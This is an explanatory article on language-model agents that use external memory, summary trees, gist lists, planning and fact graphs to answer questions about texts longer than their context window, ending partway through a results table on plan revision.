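# Language-model agents with external memory for reading texts longer than the context window

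## Why long texts are hard for language models, and what an agent does about it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in response, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Every model has a limit on how much it can take in at once, and much of the material people want to ask about exceeds it, such as a company's archive or several years of chat messages. One way around the limit is to keep the text outside the model and let the model fetch parts of it as it works. Researchers call a model that works like this an agent, and they call the text and notes it can consult its external memory. They disagree about how to build such agents and whether anyone still needs them now that the limits have grown so large.

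Text length for language models is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates a token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in per call, and the model's output usually counts toward this limit.

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, estimated *The Old Man and the Sea* at 37,000 tokens, *Great Expectations* at 245,000, *The Lord of the Rings* at 640,000 and *War and Peace* at 753,000. All four fit in the largest current context windows. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for each of its four current Claude models. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000, with at most 922,000 for input, and the website AI Toolbox gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models. The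 King James Bible, at roughly 1.04 million tokens, is a little too long for Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have windows of about 256,000 tokens. An app may also allow less text than its model can handle. According to AI Toolbox, the Gemini app allows only 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, which is less than *The Old Man and the Sea*.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2026) tested systems on questions that each came with 1,000 documents, totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. A model with a fixed window cannot accept an input that long, so some of the text has to be cut. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens, removed the middle of any text that exceeded a model's window. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a window of 200,000 tokens, scored 66.4 at a length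 of 128,000 tokens and 54.4 at 256,000. Part of that drop must come from the text that was cut.

### Context rot

A model's answers can also get worse as its input grows, even when the input fits in the window. This is called context rot. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues described an early form of it as getting "lost in the middle". Models answered best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the input. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by more than 30 percent when the passage was in between.

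*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) popularized the term "context rot". It was published by Chroma, which builds retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in the result. Each of 18 models answered 306 questions about past chats twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better on the short version. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, replied that there were no dates for two events when the dates were there. In a separate test that hid one sentence at eleven different depths of a long text, the sentence's position made no notable difference.

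The chat comparison does not isolate length, though, because whoever prepared the short version had already found the relevant parts. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove that difference. They put the evidence for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, filled the space between with unrelated essays, and separately checked whether the model could recite the evidence word for word. With the input stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2 percent. Accuracy also fell when blank space replaced the essays, and when the filler was masked so that the model could not attend to it but the evidence stayed just as far from the question. With masking,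 Llama lost 21.1 points from a starting accuracy of 62.8. Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. GPT-4o lost one point on the same kind of problem with 30,000 tokens of blank space.

For tasks where the model only has to find something, Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes Du and colleagues' conclusion that length alone does harm. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of other material and asked for the code. With neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed at 96 to 100 percent accuracy. When the filler was statements in the same format, some giving a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at the same lengths.

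The explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its window as it produces the next one. Each token receives a score, and the weight on the evidence is its share of the total:

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s^*$ is the score of the evidence and the $s_j$ are the scores of everything else. A thousand irrelevant tokens with low scores hardly change the sum. But if another sentence scores as high as the evidence, the evidence gets only half the weight, and with nine such sentences it gets a tenth. Across 126,473 trials on five small models, the measured weight on the evidence accounted for 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the model's loss, while input length accounted for 2 to 8 percent. Liu did not intervene on the attention itself, so this is a correlation.

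Liu also found that masking filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Masking creates gaps between positions that don't occur in training, so it is a poor way to test the effect of length. Liu's result still does not refute Du's, because Du's problems require reasoning as well as finding information, and accuracy fell from 59.1 to 36.0 percent when Liu padded multiple-choice questions with 4,096 tokens of blank space.

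All of that evidence concerns small models, mostly at lengths below 33,000 tokens. Evidence on stronger models also suggests that competing text makes long inputs hard. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded visual puzzles with unrelated ones until the input grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's score went from 44.2 to 42.0 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The retrieval test in *ATLAS* instead asks for one particular reply in a long conversation full of similar requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose window holds a million tokens, averaged 85.0 on this test over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 over lengths up to one million. Across all *ATLAS* tasks, extending the range in this way lowered the scores of the 26 models by 24.3 percent on average, with Claude Opus 4.6 losing 8.5 percent and GLM-4.7 60.5 percent. The average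 includes models that received truncated texts, and the test predates the current flagships.

Real documents are more like the conversation than the puzzles, because a contract has amendments and a person who chats with an assistant for a year will mention more than one address. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the scores of 26 models fell by a median of 10.4 points when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and most models invented more answers about information that was not in the documents.

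### The agent loop

An agent avoids putting the whole text in the window. It is a model called in a loop by a program, the harness, which supplies the instructions and tools and decides what stays in the window. Belcak and colleagues used a very simple harness. It first sends the model the question and a list of available commands, while the text stays in a file. The model replies with one command. The harness runs it, adds the command and its result to the conversation, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model issues the command to submit an answer.

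Suppose a model is asked who paid for Pip's rise in *Great Expectations*. It might search for "benefactor" and find the passage in which the lawyer Jaggers tells Pip that the name is to stay secret. The passage doesn't name him, but it suggests that the answer comes later, so the model could then open later chapters until the convict Magwitch returns and reveals himself. At that point it has read a few thousand tokens of a 245,000-token book. Researchers use the term navigation for choosing step by step which part to open next.

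The loop does not fully solve the problem, because every result the harness adds takes up room, and a long search can fill the window just as a long book can. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four flagship models on long searches and found that the models gave up, or gave uncertain wrong answers, well before the window was full. For this reason, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter note when it grows too long. An agent's working memory is what it carries in its window from one step to the next, and much of the design of these systems involves choosing what goes into it.

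### Lexical and vector search

Most agents need a way to find a passage without reading everything before it. Lexical search matches words or patterns, as the command-line tool grep does. Vector search converts each chunk of text into a list of numbers, using a model trained to give similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. It then returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the query's.

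Lexical search fails when the question and the relevant passage share no distinctive words. In an example Chroma takes from an earlier benchmark, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only relevant sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." A search for "Helsinki" finds nothing. Vector search might find the sentence, because the Kiasma museum is in Helsinki and the two names tend to appear in the same texts.

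Vector search is weak when thousands of passages mean nearly the same thing and differ only in one exact detail. For example, in a file of lines in the style of Liu's test, each giving the secret code of a different noun, the lines about the river and the window have similar vectors, so the search may not rank the right one first. A pattern match on "code of the river" finds the right line directly.

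Neither method determines which of several matching passages is correct. If one line gives the river's code and a later line changes it, a search at best returns both lines, and the model has to read them.

### How the evidence grows with the text

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's effective window depends on the task, and they classify tasks by how much of the text the answer depends on as the text gets longer. In a constant task, this amount stays the same. For example, finding one phrase in unrelated text takes one passage, however long the text is. A linear task, such as counting the questions about places in a long list, needs nearly every entry. A quadratic task, such as listing all the contradictory pairs in a set of records, needs nearly every pair of entries.

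| Kind of task | Example | Items to check in 1,000 entries | In 2,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Find one stated fact | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | Classify and count every entry | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Quadratic | Compare every pair of entries | 499,500 | 1,999,000 |

Constant, linear and quadratic tasks put different demands on memory. For a constant task, the agent can forget almost everything it reads, provided it recognises the right passage when it sees it, and search helps enormously because it skips the rest. Search is of little use for a linear task, because the agent must read every entry. The working memory can stay small, since a running count is enough, but if the model misses or misjudges an entry, the error goes into the total and no later step will catch it. Quadratic tasks need more memory because the two halves of a pair may lie hundreds of pages apart. The agent must keep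 notes on the first half until it reaches the second, and it cannot predict which entries will matter, so its notes grow with the text. The task is easier when a short label captures all that matters about an entry, because the model can label each entry once and ordinary code can compare the labels.

GPT-5's performance differs sharply between these tasks, even on texts that fit comfortably in its window of 272,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that it handles the constant task well as the text grows. On OOLONG, a linear benchmark of classifying and counting, it scored 44.0 out of 100 at 131,000 tokens. On their quadratic version of the same data, it scored 0.1 at only 32,000 tokens. The two benchmarks are scored differently, so the gap is not exact, but 0.1 is close to zero. Linear and quadratic tasks are both information-dense, meaning that the answer depends on most of the text rather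 than a few passages.

### The rival positions

Some researchers turn the text into summaries or an index of facts before any question arrives. The agent then works mainly from these and returns to the original text when it needs detail.

Other systems do the work after the question is known. The model plans what it has to find out, then follows links between passages from fact to fact, using what it finds at each step to decide where to look next.

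In a simpler design, the model reads the text from beginning to end, one chunk at a time, and rewrites a short memory after each chunk. It then uses that memory to produce the final answer.

Another approach leaves the original text unchanged and gives the model a programming environment in which to search it, split it into pieces and count things in it. Recursive language models take this approach and can also make new model calls on pieces of the text.

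Finally, some people would put the whole text in the window and ask the question directly. They point out that this needs no elaborate harness and leaves no passage out, and they expect models to keep improving at long inputs.

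## Summarising the text before the question arrives

People often ask many questions about the same text, such as an archive of contracts, and an agent that starts from the raw files has to search them again for each one. If a model reads the archive once and writes summaries, it can answer each later question from a few of them and open the original only where it needs the exact words. The summaries also give the model an overview. Search returns passages that resemble the question, but a scene in a novel may make sense only to someone who knows what happened two hundred pages earlier. The summaries don't have to preserve everything, because the original stays in storage. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that a summary used as an index to recoverable text can be very short without any risk of losing information.

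MemWalker and ReadAgent, from 2023 and 2024, set the pattern for this approach. MemWalker arranges its summaries in a tree, which the model navigates from general to specific, while ReadAgent keeps them in a flat list that the model reads in full. Both ran on models with small context windows that were far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date, but their designs are still in use.

### MemWalker's tree

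In *Walking Down the Memory Maze*, Chen, Pasunuru and colleagues (2023) built MemWalker on Stable Beluga 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters and a context window of 4,096 tokens. They steered it only with written instructions, without additional training.

The first stage does not depend on the question. A program cuts the text into chunks of 1,000 or 1,200 tokens, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins neighbouring summaries, up to five or eight at a time, into a parent node. If the joined text is too long, the model compresses it. The program repeats this on the parents until a single node, the root, covers the entire text.

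When a question arrives, the model starts at the root and sees the summaries of the nodes directly below. It picks the summary most likely to contain information about the answer, writing out its reasons before giving its number. The program moves to that node and shows the summaries below it, repeating the process until the model reaches a chunk of the original text. There the model either answers or reports that the chunk is not enough. If it is not enough, the program returns the model to the parent node, where it can choose again. After three unreadable replies in a row, the search ends without an answer.

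The program adds summaries of the nodes the model has already visited to each new prompt, trimming them if they outgrow the window. Without this working memory, a prompt containing a chunk from the middle of a story would lack the context needed to identify the characters.

In one search, the model had to find why Ro, a young Martian in a science-fiction story, changed his mind about the people of Mars being backward. At the root, it picked the summary that covered Ro's dealings with visitors from Earth. It then opened a chunk in which Ro carries stones to fight off invaders, found nothing about a change of mind, and turned back. The next chunk began with Ro doubting his earlier view, and the model used it to answer the question.

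### How much reading a tree saves

A text of 512 chunks with 1,000 tokens each is about twice as long as *Great Expectations*. If every node has eight children, the 512 chunk summaries form 64 groups, the 64 group summaries form eight groups, and the summaries of those eight form the root. Getting from the root to a single chunk takes three choices, since 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. In general, finding a chunk in a text of $n$ chunks with $b$ children per node takes $\log_b n$ choices, so a text $b$ times as long adds only one more.

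The table counts the tokens the model reads, assuming that every summary is 150 tokens long and leaving out the fixed instructions.

| Step | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise 512 chunks | 512 | 512,000 |
| Summarise 64 groups of eight summaries | 64 | 76,800 |
| Summarise eight groups of eight | 8 | 9,600 |
| Write the root | 1 | 1,200 |
| **Whole index** | **585** | **599,600** |
| Make three choices among eight summaries | 3 | 3,600 |
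| Read one chunk | 1 | 1,000 |
| Carry the chosen summaries as working memory | – | 900 |
| **One question** | **4** | **5,500** |

Building the tree index takes 17 percent more reading than going through the text once, and each question then requires reading about one percent of the text. The index is therefore wasteful for a single question. By the second question it requires less reading, with 610,600 tokens against 1,024,000 for reading the whole text twice, and after a hundred questions it requires about 1/45 as much. The model also has to write 585 summaries, or about 88,000 tokens. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the index becomes cheaper than rereading at the third question.

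The saving depends on the model choosing well. If it picks the right child nine times in ten, it makes three right choices in a row, and so reaches the right chunk on the first attempt, only 73 percent of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). The choice at the top is also the least informed, since each 150-token summary there covers 64,000 tokens of text. *Semantic Compression Trees* (Farooq, 2026) traced most failures in a later tree system, which chose branches by vector similarity, to this first step.

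Chen and colleagues varied the shape of the tree on one of their datasets. Larger chunks generally worked better, and so did more children per node, up to a plateau. Both make the tree shallower, so the model has fewer chances to go wrong, but each summary covers more and each choice is harder.

### What MemWalker's tests showed

Chen and colleagues used three datasets. QuALITY has four-option multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly stories, and the question writers had read the whole text. SummScreenFD contains television and film scripts, and GovReport contains reports by two US government research offices. The last two were made for testing summarisation, so the researchers had a model turn the reference summaries into "who" questions and a person check the answers. The samples had only 187, 306 and 101 questions, respectively.

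MemWalker had four rivals on the same base model. One was vector search. In another, recurrence, the model reads the text in order and carries a summary forward. In the other two it gets as much of the beginning or the end of the text as fits. These are the percentages of correct answers on the longer texts in each dataset:

| Method | QuALITY (over 8,000 tokens) | SummScreenFD (over 6,000) | GovReport (over 12,000) |
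|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | 56.0 | 45.4 | 33.8 |
| Vector search | 64.8 | 62.2 | 52.1 |
| Beginning of the text | 64.8 | 62.7 | 56.3 |
| End of the text | 72.5 | 63.1 | 50.0 |
| MemWalker | 73.6 | 64.5 | 60.4 |

MemWalker scored highest in every column and beat recurrence by a wide margin, but its lead over the better of the two truncated inputs was only 1.1, 1.4 and 4.1 points. All the QuALITY percentages fit a subset of 91 questions, which would mean 67 correct answers for MemWalker and 66 for a model that saw only the end of each story. On the full QuALITY sample, the model that saw only the end scored higher, at 70.1 to MemWalker's 67.4. However, truncation requires choosing which end of a text to keep without knowing which will work better, and MemWalker avoids that choice. Keeping the end worked better on QuALITY, while keeping the beginning worked better on GovReport.

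The questions in two of the datasets probably favoured the tree because they were made from reference summaries. Such questions are about things a summary writer thought worth keeping, and a model writing its own summaries is likely to keep them too.

The texts were also too short to show the savings in the worked example. An 8,000-token story has about eight chunks, so the model can skip little. For each question, the model read 63 to 69 percent of the text's length, including the summaries it saw.

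Without the working memory, MemWalker's accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points. The model turned back at least once on 15.0 percent of QuALITY questions, 18.6 percent of SummScreenFD questions and 18.8 percent of GovReport questions, and it still answered 70.0, 59.6 and 79.0 percent of these correctly, respectively. These rates are close to or above MemWalker's overall accuracy, so a wrong turn seems to lower accuracy only slightly when the model turns back, although the GovReport figure is based on only about 19 questions.

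Wrong turns that MemWalker doesn't notice hurt its accuracy more than those it does. It got 61 of the 187 QuALITY questions wrong, and by these rates it turned back in only about eight of those searches. In the others, the model settled for the wrong passage, misread the right one or failed to give a usable reply. Weaker base models did much worse, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the method needs a large model that follows instructions well.

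### ReadAgent's list of gists

*A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ReadAgent, a Google DeepMind system that does not use the tree. ReadAgent ran mainly on PaLM 2-L, which has a context window of 8,000 tokens.

ReadAgent uses the model to divide the text into pages. For QuALITY, the program shows the model up to 600 words at a time, with numbered labels between the paragraphs after the first 280 words. The model picks the label where a reader would naturally pause, such as the end of a scene. The text up to that label becomes a page, and the next stretch starts there. Pages divided this way gave 86.8 percent accuracy on QuALITY, compared with 85.7 percent for pages of uniform length.

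Next the model shortens each page into what Lee and colleagues call a gist. They asked it to "shorten" the page because "summarize" tended to produce a restructured text, while the shortened pages still read as a continuous story when joined. The program labels the gists with their page numbers and puts them in order. An average QUALITY text shrank from 4,122 words to 650.

When a question arrives, the model receives it with the complete list of gists and can request pages of the original. In parallel look-up, it requests all the pages in one reply. The program replaces the gists of those pages with their full text, and the model answers from the whole story in order, mostly as gists but with a few pages in full. In sequential look-up, the model requests one page at a time, and each page replaces its gist before the model requests another or stops. The model can use what it has read to choose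 the next page, but each page requires another call.

Lee and colleagues illustrate what the overview adds with a question about why an alien lands on Earth in a short story. Vector search returned four pages, including one where the alien turns out to collect animals for a zoo, and the model given those pages answered that he had come for specimens. ReadAgent opened only two of those pages, including the one about the zoo, but it also had the gists of the rest of the story, and it correctly answered that he had arrived by accident. Lee and colleagues attribute the other model's error to the missing overview and the distraction of the extra pages. They chose this story as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often such errors happen.

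ReadAgent was tested on the full QuALITY development set of 2,086 questions and on two datasets with free-form answers. NarrativeQA contains questions about whole books, averaging about 70,600 words, and film scripts, averaging about 30,000. QMSum contains questions about meeting transcripts of about 10,000 words. For NarrativeQA and QMSum, a model judged whether each answer matched the reference. The table gives each method's score at its best setting, in percent.

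| Method | QuALITY | NarrativeQA, books | NarrativeQA, films | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical search | 84.4 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 40.5 |
| Vector search | 84.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 44.6 |
| Whole text in the window | 85.8 | too long | too long | too long |
| Gists only | 77.5 | 55.8 | 54.7 | 45.0 |
| Gists with parallel look-up | 86.9 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 44.8 |
| Gists with sequential look-up | 87.2 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 49.6 |

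The NarrativeQA results are the best evidence for summarising a text in advance. On both books and films, gists alone beat both kinds of search, even though the model had no access to the original wording, and look-up added five to ten points. But the search methods were simple, and each ran only once, with the question as the query, and returned at most four pages. An agent that can search again after reading the first results would be a stronger baseline.

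On QuALITY, ReadAgent beat the full-context baseline by 1.3 points, or about 28 questions. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model scored 73.3 with the whole text and 72.1 with ReadAgent.

On QMSum, parallel look-up did not improve the score. Many of the tasks involve summarising the meeting, and the model often opened no pages because it could write the summary from the gists. Sequential look-up raised the score by 4.6 points but took up to six requests per question.

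Lee and colleagues also rebuilt MemWalker on PaLM 2-L. It scored 66.7 percent on QuALITY, below even a lexical search that returned a single page, and 11.7 percent of its searches never finished. Lee and colleagues had a competing system, but their score for MemWalker is close to the 67.4 percent that Chen and colleagues got with another model. Lee and colleagues blame the tree for part of the gap. If the evidence lies in the first and last chunks, the model has to climb back to the root and descend again. With a flat list, it can ask for both pages at once.

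The flat list's drawback is its length, which grows in proportion to the text. For the 512,000-token text above, with 150 tokens per gist, the model would read 76,800 tokens of gists for every question, about ten times what PaLM 2-L could hold, compared with 5,500 in the tree. To fit whole books into the window, Lee and colleagues raised the page limit to 3,000 words and merged pages in the longest books, which shortened the gists to about 3 percent of the text.

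### What "3.5 to 20 times" measures

ReadAgent's best-known claim is that it extends the effective context window by 3.5 to 20 times. The figure comes from a compression rate, which compares the words the model has in its window at the most demanding step, gists and opened pages together, with the words in the full text:

$$\text{CR} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{words in the window}}{\text{words in the full text}}\right)$$

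On QuALITY, with up to two pages opened, the compression rate was 72.17 percent, so the window held 27.83 percent of the text. The full text was therefore about 3.6 times as long as what the window held, a ratio Lee and colleagues give as 3.5. On the NarrativeQA books, with one page opened, the compression rate was about 95 percent, so the full text was about 20 times as long.

The highest scores came from settings that compress less. Sequential look-up, which did best on QuALITY, had a compression rate of 58.53 percent, or about 2.4-fold compression. The best setting on the books compressed about 16-fold.

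The multiple measures how small a context window would be enough, and it doesn't count the reading needed to write the gists. With pages of 280 to 600 words, the model may read the text up to 2.1 times to place the page breaks and then once more to write the gists. ReadAgent therefore reduces total reading only when it answers several questions about the same text. QuALITY has about nine questions per text, and answering all of them from the full texts took 8.7 million words of reading. ReadAgent needed 6.5 million words when it opened one page per question (25 percent less) and 7.5 million when it opened up to five (14 percent less). The saving would be larger for longer texts with more questions each.

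### What the summary leaves out

The main objection to summarising in advance is that the model writes the summary before it knows the question. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the write-before-query barrier in *From Lossy to Verified*. In their example, a user mentions a severe peanut allergy, but the summary records only "dietary preferences", so the allergy is missing when the user later asks whether a snack is safe.

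*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) puts the objection in mathematical form. Suppose a history consists of $n$ unrelated yes-or-no facts and a later question will ask about one of them. A writer who doesn't know which one must keep all $n$ bits, because two histories that differ in a single fact need different notes if the question might be about that fact. A writer who sees the question first and can reread the history needs to keep only one bit. The requirement is less strict for real texts, because their facts are related and some questions are more likely than others. The proof also assumes that the reader cannot go back to the original text, but ReadAgent and MemWalker allow this.

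Which details a summary loses depends on the instructions. Kyrkewood (2026), in *The Sleeping Agent*, had a small Claude model compress long conversations, with instructions to keep facts, causes, decisions and plans. Only 3 percent of the dates and times survived word for word. When Kyrkewood added one sentence telling the model to preserve them, 62 percent survived, and accuracy on questions about when something happened rose from 16 to 47 percent. This worked because Kyrkewood knew that such questions would come. *WhenLoss* (2026) has the model write likely questions about each passage before choosing what to keep, but details needed for unexpected questions can still be lost.

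Look-up is the better answer to the objection, and ReadAgent's results support it. When Lee and colleagues raised the maximum page length from 400 to 1,200 words, the gists lost more detail, and accuracy from the gists alone fell from 78.9 to 74.0 percent. When the agent could also open up to five pages, accuracy fell only from 86.8 to 85.7 percent, so it could still recover most of what the gists had lost.

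However, whether an agent can find a detail that the summary omits depends on the question. In one of Kyrkewood's examples, a woman named Caroline mentions that she went to a support group on 7 May, and the summary keeps the visit but drops the date. An agent asked when Caroline went to the support group can tell from the summary which passage to open, and will find the date there. But if the question is what Caroline did on 7 May, the agent can't tell which passage to open, because no summary contains the date. A lexical search of the original text for "7 May" would find the line.

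The model also has to detect when the summary is not enough. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them, Zhu and colleagues found that answers from summaries alone were right 75.5 percent of the time, and answers from the original text 87.3 percent. They then trained a small model to decide, for each question, whether to answer from the summaries or open the original. Accuracy rose to 85.1 percent, closing about four fifths of the gap, with 54 percent fewer tokens than always reading the original.

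The small model identified 72 percent of the questions for which the summaries were inadequate and the original text would have helped. For the rest, the summary apparently looked sufficient, as a phrase like "dietary preferences" might. Lee and colleagues warn that a model in this position may invent the missing detail without any sign of having done so. Linking each summary to its source pages raised accuracy on the questions for which the system opened the original, from 77.5 percent when it had to search for the right page to 81.7 percent.

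If a system discards the original text, no later step can recover what the summary left out. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) tested seven memory systems that replace the source text with extracted facts or summaries. Even when the model could see everything a system had stored, it scored 7.6 to 29.4 points lower than it did with the relevant original passages. Some of that gap may come from the length and order of the stored material, since two systems that kept the original text also scored about four points lower.

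*Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) describes a current index in which the system moves through linked summaries from a root, much as MemWalker does. If the pages it reaches do not contain the answer, the system goes to the most relevant part of the source document and answers from there. This would let it answer the question about 7 May, provided it detects that the summaries lack the answer.

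## Planning the search and following links between facts

Some questions need evidence from several places in a text, and often an agent cannot look for the second piece until it has found the first. *THOR* (2026) gives the example "Which university did the author of The Hobbit attend?" In a large collection, a search for "university" returns passages about hundreds of people. The agent has to first find out who wrote the book, then search for where that person studied. Researchers call a question like this a multi-hop question and each lookup a hop.

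A summary tree leads the model to one passage at a time and does little to connect passages that lie far apart. Agents for multi-hop questions therefore break the question into smaller ones before reading or follow direct links between facts, and they often do both.

### Writing a plan before reading

*PEARL* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write its plan for each question as a short program, built from a list of actions. To make the list, the researchers first gave GPT-4 seven example actions and had it propose more after seeing the training questions of QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. One proposed action was to analyse the relationship between two characters. GPT-4 produced 407 actions, but many were duplicates or too specific, and the full list did not fit in its 8,000-token window, so the researchers had it merge and generalise them until 81 remained.

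The model writes a plan from the actions and the question, without seeing the story. Each step applies one action and can use the results of earlier steps. If the question is why a character called Simon looks for a bottle of aspirin, the first step finds the event and the second finds the reason for it. The model then carries out the steps in order, receiving the whole story, the action and the earlier results each time. In this example, it concludes that Simon has a hangover from too much beer.

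Sun and colleagues tested PEARL on 1,000 QuALITY questions without showing the model the answer options. A model then matched each free-form answer to the closest option. On the 698 questions that human annotators rated as needing a long stretch of the story, PEARL got 70.9 percent right, compared with 64.3 percent when GPT-4 answered directly. On the other 302, PEARL scored slightly lower than GPT-4, at 77.8 percent against 79.1 percent. In one story, GPT-4 found six names that seemed to belong to the wives of a man called Dan Merrol. PEARL also accounted for the later revelation that these were memories from the donors of parts of his brain, and correctly answered that he had one wife.

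The plan alone produced about half of the gain. When the model was given its plan but answered without carrying it out, it scored 67.3 percent on the long-context questions. Replacing the 81 actions with a single all-purpose one lowered accuracy to 64 percent, no better than having no plan.

PEARL takes in the whole text at every step, so the text must fit in the window, and the model read 4.4 times as many tokens as it did when answering directly. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *GraphReader*, later reran PEARL on a version of GPT-4 with a 128,000-token window. It did better than a single pass on QuALITY but worse on all four of their main datasets. On MuSiQue, which has questions of two to four hops, PEARL scored 45.0 percent and the single pass scored 52.0 percent.

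### Turning the text into a graph

Li and colleagues' own system, GraphReader, also starts with a plan, but it never puts the whole text in the window. They limited each call to 4,000 tokens. The program cuts the text into chunks of up to 2,000 tokens, and the model rewrites each chunk as atomic facts, short sentences that each state one thing. The model also lists the key elements of each fact: its important nouns, verbs and adjectives.

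Each key element becomes a node in a graph, and the node holds every fact that mentions it. The program links two nodes when the key element of one appears in the facts of the other. In *Great Expectations*, the fact that Magwitch is Estella's father would be stored in both characters' nodes and link them. An agent that starts at Estella could move to Magwitch without knowing where the book reveals this.

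The model first writes down what it needs to know to answer the question. For example, if asked whether Danny or Alice had the longer tennis career, it plans to find when each career began and ended and then compare their lengths. It scores the key elements for relevance, and the program starts a separate search from each of five nodes.

At a node, the model reads the atomic facts, grouped by the chunk they came from, then either opens some of those chunks in full or moves to a neighbouring node. After reading a chunk, it can open the previous or next one, continue with the other chunks it picked, or stop. It records useful findings in a notebook. Each search ends after at most ten actions. The model then answers from all five notebooks, going with the majority where they disagree.

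Opening the chunks recovers much of what the atomic facts leave out. On HotpotQA, a set of two-hop questions, the atomic facts contained 76.4 percent of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while the final notebooks contained 90.5 percent.

Li and colleagues compared GraphReader with GPT-4 reading up to 128,000 tokens at once. They mixed the documents needed for multi-hop questions with unrelated ones to reach five lengths, and asked 50 questions at each. The table gives the percentage of answers that a strict model grader accepted. In the middle column, GPT-4 read the text in order, one chunk at a time, and carried notes forward.

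| Length of text (tokens) | Whole text, 128,000-token window | In order with notes, 4,000-token window | GraphReader, 4,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 38 | 22 | 42 |
| 32,000 | 26 | 26 | 32 |
| 64,000 | 22 | 28 | 30 |
| 128,000 | 16 | 24 | 28 |
| 256,000 | 14 | 26 | 30 |

At the shortest length, GraphReader's lead over GPT-4 given the whole text is two questions out of 50, which chance could easily explain. At the longest, the lead is eight questions, but GPT-4 received only as much of the beginning of the text as fitted in its window. At that length, GraphReader was also only two questions ahead of reading in order, a much simpler method. Its lead over that method was much larger, 33.0 to 14.8, on a second measure based on the words shared between the answer and the reference.

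Li and colleagues also tested the plan and the navigation separately. Without the written plan, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points (four to eight questions) on each of four datasets. When the program picked nodes at random instead of letting the model choose, accuracy fell by 12 to 24 points. The model's choice of nodes mattered far more than the written plan, perhaps because the model has the question in its input at every step and can infer what is still missing.

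### How a wrong first answer spoils the second

Later systems write the plan as a list of subquestions in which a placeholder stands for an answer the agent does not have yet. For the question about *The Hobbit*, the plan would be:

1. Who is the author of *The Hobbit*?
2. Which university did [answer 1] attend?

Suppose the collection also covers the *Hobbit* films, and the search for step 1 returns a page about them. The model answers "Peter Jackson" because he directed the films and co-wrote their scripts. Step 2 then becomes "Which university did Peter Jackson attend?" Jackson left school at 16, so no passage answers this. The page on J. R. R. Tolkien, which covers his years at Oxford, may be in the same collection, but the agent never searches for it because none of its queries contains Tolkien's name.

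A failed search of this kind can also serve as a warning. Luo, Wu and Feng (2026), in *D²Plan*, trained small models to rewrite the rest of the plan when a subquestion stays unanswered after a set number of searches. In the example, the model could replace the failed step with two new ones:

1. Who wrote the 1937 novel *The Hobbit*?
2. Which university did [answer 1] attend?

The date and the word "novel" steer the search away from the films. Step 1 now gives Tolkien, and step 2 gives Oxford.

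The repair depends on the search failing. If the model had answered step 1 with Fran Walsh, another writer of the films, the agent would have found in step 2 that Walsh studied at Victoria University of Wellington. Every search would have succeeded, so nothing would have prompted a revision, and the agent would have given a wrong answer.

To catch this error, a system has to check the first answer before building on it. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a separate model to judge each step. In one of its cases, an agent without the check looked up the television network NBC instead of CBS, repeated the same useless search four times and then made up an answer. With the check, the agent recognised the wrong intermediate conclusion and found the right chain. Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026) acknowledge in *GRASP* that their planning agent has no such check, so once it accepts a wrong answer, every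 later step builds on it.

Luo and colleagues measured what planning and revision each contribute, using a model with 3 billion parameters that searched Wikipedia. They trained one version with no plan and one with a plan it could not change. The full version could also make later subquestions more specific after each answer and rewrite the plan after a failure. These are the percentages of answers that a model judged correct on three sets of multi-hop questions:

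| Version | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 50.0 | 28.1 | 21.8 |
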